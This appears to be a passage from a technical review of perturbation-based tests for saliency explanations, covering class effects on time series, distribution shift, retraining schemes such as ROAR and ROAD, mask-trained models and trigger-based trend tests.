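Some of the counts are stronger evidence of a class effect. On FordA, with the nine fills that replace single time points rather than blocks, between 1,743 and 1,746 series changed label for six of the seven explanation methods. That is about 48% of the series, and one of the two classes makes up 48.7% of the training set. Probably nearly every series in that class changed label and almost none in the other did. On FordB, most counts for single-point fills are 1,777 of 3,636, again close to the share of one class.

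Such counts are a poor measure of the explanations. Six methods with different rankings get practically the same count, because it depends on the class and not on how early the label changed. The area under the curve would at least reflect the timing.

The class effect also depends on whether the fill value replaces single points or blocks. On FordB, replacing single points with zeros changed 1,777 labels under the plain gradient, while replacing blocks with zeros changed 3,425. A long flat stretch can evidently change predictions that scattered zeros leave unchanged.

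The best method also depends on the replacement value. On FordA, occlusion changed the most labels when single points were replaced with zeros (2,029), but the plain gradient changed the most when blocks of points were replaced with unusually low values (2,088, against 1,639 for occlusion). Schlegel and Keim therefore recommend combining several replacement values.

### When a steep drop misleads

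Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argue that performance loss from removing the most relevant parts is misleading on time series unless researchers also test the least relevant parts. In their 2025 extension, Šimić and colleagues describe four problems with using the most-relevant-first area alone:

1. A fill that changes the input too strongly can make the class probability collapse in both removal orders, so a small area says nothing about the explanation.
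2. A slowly falling curve can look plausible even if the scores are random, so the area needs a random baseline.
3. The area does not reveal whether a method ranks the points backwards, which would be easy to correct.
4. An average can hide a method that works well only for some examples, such as those of one class.

To address the fourth problem, they introduced the Perturbation Effect Size (PES). It is the share of examples with a positive Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) minus the share with a negative one. The Consistency-Magnitude Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the average DDS and the PES, or 0 if their signs conflict. As a check, they compared a trained ResNet with an untrained one on FordA. With the best fill, the highest CMI of any explanation method was 0.45 for the trained network and 0.001 for the untrained one.

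Neither new measure reliably reveals a class gap. Suppose half the examples have a DDS of 1 and the other half, all from the second class, have scores barely above zero. The average DDS is .5, but the PES is 1 because every score is positive, and the CMI is .67. The class-adjusted score would be close to 0.

Šimić and colleagues recommend three default fills: zeros, the series mean and a Laplace filter, which replaces each value with a measure of how sharply the series bends there. These had the best overall results among 23 fills, but zeros also had one of the largest class gaps in the study by Baer and colleagues. The recommended procedure may even strengthen the effect, because it ranks the methods separately for each fill and weights each ranking by the square of the highest CMI. A fill with a highest CMI of .45 gets 81 times the weight of one with .05, even if its advantage comes from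 a single class.

Šimić and colleagues also found that the best fills for ResNet on FordA differed between recordings with and without a symptom of engine trouble, and that scores were higher for recordings with a symptom. They suggest that the network needs only a few time steps to detect a symptom but many to rule one out. Another possible explanation is that the fill itself resembles a healthy recording. Both studies stopped their curves at 50 percent. Continuing to 100 percent would help to distinguish the two explanations, because widely spread evidence would eventually disappear, while a fill that supports the prediction would preserve the label.

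Newer work varies the fill and reports it. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) computes areas under the accuracy curve for a classifier that first converts each patch of a series into probabilities over a set of concepts. The paper replaces these probabilities with zeros, equal values or the training average for that position, and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats perturbation scores for medical images as complementary evidence because the scores depend on such choices.

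### A comparison with known features

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) created eight two-class datasets with known features to find out when class differences arise. Each series is 150 steps of random noise with one feature (a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend) added at a random position. In four datasets, the feature is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it is twice as long, at 60 steps instead of 30.

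They explained ResNet and InceptionTime with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, and calculated degradation scores with zeros and with Gaussian noise. They also measured how well high saliency scores matched the position of the feature, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

Averaged over networks and explanation methods, the match with the known feature was better for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 on six. The rank correlations between the two measures, calculated for each dataset and class, ranged from only −.18 to .29. For example, when occlusion was used to explain ResNet's classification of weak and strong waves, the match with the feature was .31 for weak waves and .68 for strong ones. With zeros as the replacement value, the degradation scores were .56 for weak waves and .23 for strong ones.

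The contradiction comes mostly from ResNet. On all six datasets without level shifts, the match with the known feature is better for class 1 with both networks. The average degradation score contradicts this by being better for class 0 on all six datasets with ResNet, but on only two with InceptionTime. Both networks use the same data and fills, so which class reacts more strongly depends partly on what the network has learned.

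In the simplest account of the fill effect, class 1 should be the more sensitive class, because replacing half of a 60-step feature should make a class 1 series look like class 0. For pulses and waves of different lengths, InceptionTime followed this pattern but ResNet did the opposite, so the account does not hold for both models.

The disagreement does not prove that the degradation score is wrong. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may need only part of a feature, such as the moment when a level shift begins. In the datasets with different lengths, the noise after a 30-step feature shows that the feature has ended, so it is also evidence, like the blank space at the top of a handwritten "4". An explanation that highlights this noise could be faithful and still count as wrong.

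The test also replaces as many steps as the feature contains. In the datasets where feature length differs by class, it perturbs 20 percent of a class 0 series but 40 percent of a class 1 series, so this cut-off may explain part of the class difference.

### Opposite-class values and negative scores

Another approach is to choose a fill that opposes each prediction. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP explanations using InterpretTime and AUC Difference, a measure that uses such a fill.

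InterpretTime originally replaced points with random noise. Papadeas and colleagues used an extended version with four fills, three of which AMEE also uses. InterpretTime perturbs only points with positive saliency scores and measures the relative drop in the probability of the original prediction. AUC Difference subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. It ranks points by the absolute value of their scores and fills them with values from the average series of the class least similar to the original prediction, according to the classifier.

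The treatment of negative scores can matter a great deal. If only two of ten equal segments have positive scores, InterpretTime never replaces more than 20 percent of the series when it removes the most relevant points. AUC Difference eventually replaces the whole series, and it starts with a negative segment if that segment has the largest absolute score.

Replacing values with the opposite class's average should make the curve end low for every class, which a constant fill cannot do when there are two classes. However, this works only if the series are aligned in time. If a vibration occurs at a different moment in every recording, averaging cancels it out, and the fill may be close to zeros.

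The two evaluation methods usually agreed. The study covers five datasets, four classifiers and eight ways of dividing a series into segments. It also varies the background, the values with which SHAP represents missing parts when it calculates saliency scores. This was either all zeros or the average training series. The evaluation methods clearly disagreed about the better background in three cases:

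| Dataset and classifier | AUC Difference | InterpretTime |
|---|---|---|
| GunPoint, MiniRocket | Average | Zeros |
| Military press, MiniRocket | Average | Zeros with two fills, average with two |
| Star brightness, ResNet | Little difference | Zeros with the global mean, average with the local mean, little difference with noise |

MiniRocket is a faster relative of ROCKET. In the GunPoint case, accuracy under the average-background explanation fell slightly and then rose as InterpretTime replaced more points. This would happen if the replacement values pushed some series back towards their true class.

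Part of the disagreement may arise because the fill resembles one of the backgrounds. The local mean is the average value at each time step, much like the average background, and favours that background in both of the last two cases. The global mean is a constant, like the zero background, and favours zeros in both. An evaluation may therefore score an explanation higher when both represent missing values in the same way. The two evaluation methods differ in both their fills and their treatment of negative scores, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

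Papadeas and colleagues suspect that another cause is the lack of added noise in their training data. InterpretTime was designed for networks trained with such noise, but they left it out because it had reduced the accuracy of other kinds of classifier in preliminary tests.

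## Distribution shift: retraining, mask-trained models and alternative tests

A classifier that was not trained on perturbed inputs can misclassify them for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A photograph with a third of its pixels greyed out has lost some of its content, but it also contains specks and hard edges that no training photograph had. Both changes can lower accuracy, and the accuracy-perturbation curve shows only their combined effect. This mismatch with the training data, called distribution shift, is the main objection to judging explanations by removal.

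Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large the effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information that such a network needs, and about 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost were not due to missing information.

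### When random selection scores best

If unfamiliar inputs cause most of the drop, a ranking made without any information about the model can score very well. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, call this random dominance. One of their examples is a network that detects security flaws in program code. Removing the 20% of words ranked highest lowered its score for one sample by 72%, whether the ranking came from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Removing a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

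Three traditional tests compared ten explanation methods, using the 10 percent of pixels that each method ranked highest in each image. The reduction test removes those pixels, which corresponds to one point on a deletion curve. The synthesis test copies them onto a black image, and the augmentation test copies them onto an image of another class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, occlusion, integrated gradients, and a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients clearly scored best. On two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, all ten methods scored about the same, and random selection beat most of them in the reduction test.

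Results from a detector of unfamiliar inputs support the distribution-shift explanation. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 10% of the intact test images, 59% of the images from the augmentation test, 64% from the reduction test and almost 100% from the synthesis test.

Random selection probably does so well on photographs because it scatters replacements across the image, disrupting the small local patterns that convolutional networks rely on. When an explanation concentrates on the object, replacing the pixels it ranks highest leaves the rest of the image unchanged. On MNIST, most randomly chosen pixels are already black background, so blackening them changes little.

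### Trend tests

He and colleagues propose three tests that don't remove any part of the input. Two of them use a backdoor, an association that researchers deliberately teach a network. In their image experiments, a small white square in the corner (the trigger) makes the network give a particular label.

- **Evolving model with backdoor:** They continue training a finished network on data in which 5% of the images carry the trigger, and save copies along the way. For each copy, they record the probability of the backdoor label and the share of the trigger that the top 10 percent of saliency scores cover. The two should rise together.
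- **Partial trigger:** They keep the backdoored network fixed and add the trigger to an image in portions, from 10 to 100 percent. The probability and the coverage should again rise together.
- **Evolving model:** They save copies during ordinary training, without a backdoor. The set of top-scoring pixels should change a lot while the network's loss is changing a lot, and settle down when the loss does.

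Each test's score is the Pearson correlation between the two trends. Random selection covers about 10 percent of the trigger whatever the network has learned, so its expected correlation is near zero and it loses its advantage.

On MNIST, the average correlations over the three tests were .82 for integrated gradients, .86 for its smoothed and squared version and .75 for occlusion. On CIFAR-10, where the traditional tests had failed to separate the methods, the same three led with .62, .71 and .71. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet. Integrated gradients did best on film reviews (.82) and the code task (.45), but not on a detector of malicious PDF files, where the plain gradient averaged .66.

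A separate experiment gives the tests some support. He and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms. The network got 90% of the backgrounds right when shown them alone, but only 58% of the objects, so a faithful explanation should mostly highlight the background. Maps from the smoothed and squared version scored .81 out of 1 for similarity to a background mask, compared with .25 for integrated gradients. The trend tests also ranked the smoothed and squared version higher on this network, but the experiment covers only one network and one pair of methods.

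A correlation ignores the size of the changes. A method whose coverage of the trigger rises from 1 to 2 percent in step with the probability scores as well as one whose coverage rises from 0 to 100 percent. The evolving-model test has a related weakness, since an explanation can change whenever the network changes and still highlight the wrong pixels. The white trigger may also favour integrated gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from a reference value. With a black reference, white pixels get the largest multiplier.

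The tests need 5 to 10 saved copies or partly triggered inputs, and a backdoor that the network learns reliably. The two backdoor tests evaluate explanations of a network with an artificial shortcut, so researchers may learn little from them about how well the same methods find subtle evidence in the network they want to explain.

### Retraining on perturbed data

Hooker and colleagues deal with the mismatch by training on perturbed data. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

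1. Compute saliency scores for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better.

They applied this to ImageNet and to photographs of birds and food. At every threshold, removing pixels according to the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy gradient maps by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random.

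Retraining takes a great deal of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all. This count includes a version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest.

ROAR's retrained networks, like AMEE's referees, are different from the network being explained. If the original network recognises a bird only by its beak, a retrained one can learn to use the wings, so a perfect explanation of the original scores badly. ROAR is therefore closer to a test of informativeness than of faithfulness.

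The study's own artificial example illustrates the difference. Each input has 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive, and the vector a is non-zero for only four features. The noise η affects all 16 features in proportions given by d, and each feature also has its own noise ε. According to Hooker and colleagues, the worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Removing features in that order quickly lowers the accuracy of the original linear model, while a retrained model stays accurate until all 12 are gone.

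The original model does use those 12 features, so the early drop is not the false alarm they take it to be. The features reveal η, which the model can then subtract from the other four. Replacing the 12 features breaks that correction. A retrained model can cancel η with the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore identifies where the information about the label is, but the curve without retraining shows more about what the original model depends on.

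### Why good methods can fail after retraining

A retrained network can also use the shape of the removed area to identify the class. If a method precisely outlines a bird and the removed pixels are filled with uniform grey, the network can recognise the bird's silhouette. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on maps of the pixels a method would remove. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

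Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute another part of the problem to negative saliency scores. A classifier's class probabilities add up to 1, so a feature can support a class and still lower its probability. If part of a bird raises the network's raw output for "kite" by 1 and for "eagle" by 2, it counts against "kite". Removing pixels in order of signed score leaves such parts until last, and the retrained network can use them to recognise the bird. When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score instead, integrated gradients did better than random in their illustrated example.

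They prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and measure how much accuracy the network recovers. To save time and stay close to the original network, they retrain only its final layer, on a tenth of the training data and for a tenth of the usual number of passes. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They repeat the test with the top-ranked pixels removed, using absolute scores. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better.

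The table gives this score on ImageNet for ResNet50 and for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input-times-gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients nearly fails on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because interactions cancel along the method's path from the reference to the input. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², x₁ equals x₂ all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the gradient there is always zero. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which could explain why the smoothed version does so much better.

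The evidence for the new test is weaker. On three smaller datasets, Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, because of the methods' theoretical properties. When integrated gradients ranked first, they took this as a sign that the test worked. But integrated gradients also has an advantage in this test because its reference value is the same as the fill. Hooker and colleagues had also found that keeping the top-ranked pixels and fully retraining barely separated the methods.

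### Fill values that are harder to detect

Rong and colleagues' procedure, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), is meant to make removal harder to detect, so that the network needs no retraining. It estimates each removed pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the four direct ones a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise the exact averages.

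They compared eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 and calculated how well different versions of the test agreed. The table gives Spearman rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −.01 | .61 |
| Two removal orders, without retraining | .01 | .58 |
| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | .15 | .84 |
| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | .09 | .94 |

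Retraining makes so little difference with ROAD's fill that Rong and colleagues recommend skipping it. Without retraining, evaluating one explanation method takes 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR on the same hardware.

The eight methods are all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, however, so the correlations may not hold for a more varied set.

ROAD also handles scattered pixels poorly. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are so similar (their correlation is .89) that ROAD restores an isolated removed pixel to nearly its original value. An explanation method that highlights scattered pixels may then score badly because the test has removed hardly any information. Detail in the middle of a large removed block is harder to restore because there is little information nearby.

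### Training the original model on masked inputs

A third way to avoid the mismatch is to train the model on masked inputs before explaining it. Madsen and colleagues fine-tune the language model RoBERTa with half of every training batch intact and half masked. For each masked text, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of its tokens at random. They can therefore explain and test the same model.

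Across 16 datasets, mask training did not reduce average performance on intact text. On completely masked text, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class, while mask-trained models did at least as well as that rule.

Random masking in training does not guarantee that a model can handle the particular masks an explanation produces, so Madsen and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on each set of masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The statistical test often found signs of unfamiliar inputs in ordinary models, but in mask-trained models it did so only in a few cases at 100 percent masking. Failing to detect a mismatch does not prove that there is none.

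Most explanation methods did better than random masking on these models. On SST-2, unsigned integrated gradients had a RACU of 45.3%, compared with 32.9% in an earlier study that retrained the model after each removal. The two figures describe different models, so they don't show which test is more accurate. Methods that themselves mask tokens did best, as expected with a model that can handle masks.

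Mask training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa model failed to learn two artificial reasoning tasks in up to three of five runs. The main limitation is that mask training has to happen in advance. A researcher who wants to explain a model already in use would have to fine-tune it again, and would then be explaining a different model.

InterpretTime applies the same idea to time series by training the network with random noise, but this only brings similar perturbations into the training distribution. A long stretch of zeros may still fall outside it.

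### Testing the metric with its own best ranking

Researchers often judge removal tests by whether well-regarded explanation methods rank first. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, object that this is circular, because the tests are supposed to establish which methods are good. They instead search for the removal order with the best possible score and examine it.

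Their search starts with an order of square patches and repeatedly swaps two of them. It keeps swaps that improve the result and, early on, some that worsen it, to avoid getting stuck at an order that no single swap can improve. With 16 patches per image, the result nearly matched a theoretical limit that no order can beat. With 49 patches, it easily outperformed every explanation method tested. On ResNet-18 with one of the fills, the difference between the two removal orders was 31.7 for the search and 16.2 for GradCAM, the best existing method.

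These orders show what the score rewards and are not ground truth. With small patches, the best most-relevant-first order looks like noise, which suggests that it succeeds by disrupting the network. With 16 large patches, the best order highlights recognisable parts of the object.

Wang and Wang make four recommendations:

1. Remove patches instead of single pixels.
2. Prefer least-relevant-first, or the difference between the two orders, to most-relevant-first alone. A fast drop may come from distribution shift, but unfamiliar inputs can't easily help a method to keep the probability high.
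3. Worry less about the fill value when using patches, because black, mean and blurred fills then give similar results.
4. State whether the curve shows probabilities or the network's raw outputs, because each has a different best order.

The third recommendation does not hold for every network. On AlexNet, an older convolutional network, RISE ranks fifth of eight methods with one fill and first with another, even though every test removes patches. Testing several fills is therefore safer with patches too.

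### Does the shift affect every method equally?

One defense of the accuracy curve is that distribution shift is the same for every method, because the test uses the same classifier, fill value and share of removed pixels for all of them. If unfamiliar inputs lower accuracy by 30 points for each method, the areas are too small but the ranking is still right.

The reply depends on the cost being equal. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on intact images is .90, and two methods each select 20 percent of the pixels for removal:

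| | Method G, scattered pixels | Method H, one block |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from missing information | .10 | .20 |
| Loss from unfamiliar inputs | .30 | .05 |
| Remaining accuracy | .50 | .65 |

G looks better, although H found more of the information that the classifier needs. If unfamiliar inputs had lowered accuracy by .30 for both, H would have ranked first, with an accuracy of .40.

Such differences do occur. Wang and Wang removed patches from photographs at random, without using any knowledge of the network and without retraining it. When they filled the patches with black, the predicted probability fell faster the smaller the patches were, and fastest when they removed scattered single pixels.

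Retraining reverses the direction. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied ROAR to photographs of 200 bird species. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and measured the accuracy of the retrained networks:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | .756 | .727 | .710 | .677 | .620 |
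| One random rectangle | .659 | .438 | .282 | .171 | .053 |

Between 10 and 90 percent removal, the average height of the curve is .70 for random pixels and .31 for the rectangle. By the usual reading of ROAR, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither contains any information about the network. After retraining, a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing head.

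Real explanation methods differ in the same way. GradCAM highlights broad areas, while plain gradients produce scattered points. Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of the removed areas accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation between methods in accuracy after retraining, depending on the dataset and threshold. Blurring the saliency maps improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing its own method's maps brought the method's ROAR result level with GradCAM's.

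Song and colleagues point out that blurring a map cannot add information about the network. The blurred map may still deserve its better score, because blurring can average out noise and so produce a more accurate ranking. The random rectangles are stronger evidence that a better score can be undeserved, since they have no accurate ranking to recover.

The reply therefore works best for methods whose highlights have similar shapes, such as two versions of the plain gradient. It is unreliable for comparing plain gradients with GradCAM, and the error isn't always in the same direction. In Schlegel and Keim's FordB results, blocks of zeros changed more labels than scattered zeros did, even without retraining.

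On photographs, as on time series, a method can fall below the ordinary random baseline simply because its highlights are compact. Nguyen and colleagues' advice to discard such methods is therefore too strict.

A fairer baseline would remove regions with the same shapes as those the method selects. A researcher could shift each saliency map by a random distance, wrapping it around at the edges, and run the removal again. This preserves most of the clustering but breaks the link between the scores and the content of the image. If the original maps reduce accuracy much more than the shifted ones, the method has probably found something that the classifier uses. The perturbation still has to be mild enough for a difference to show, because if the shifted maps already reduce accuracy to chance, even a perfect explanation can do no better.
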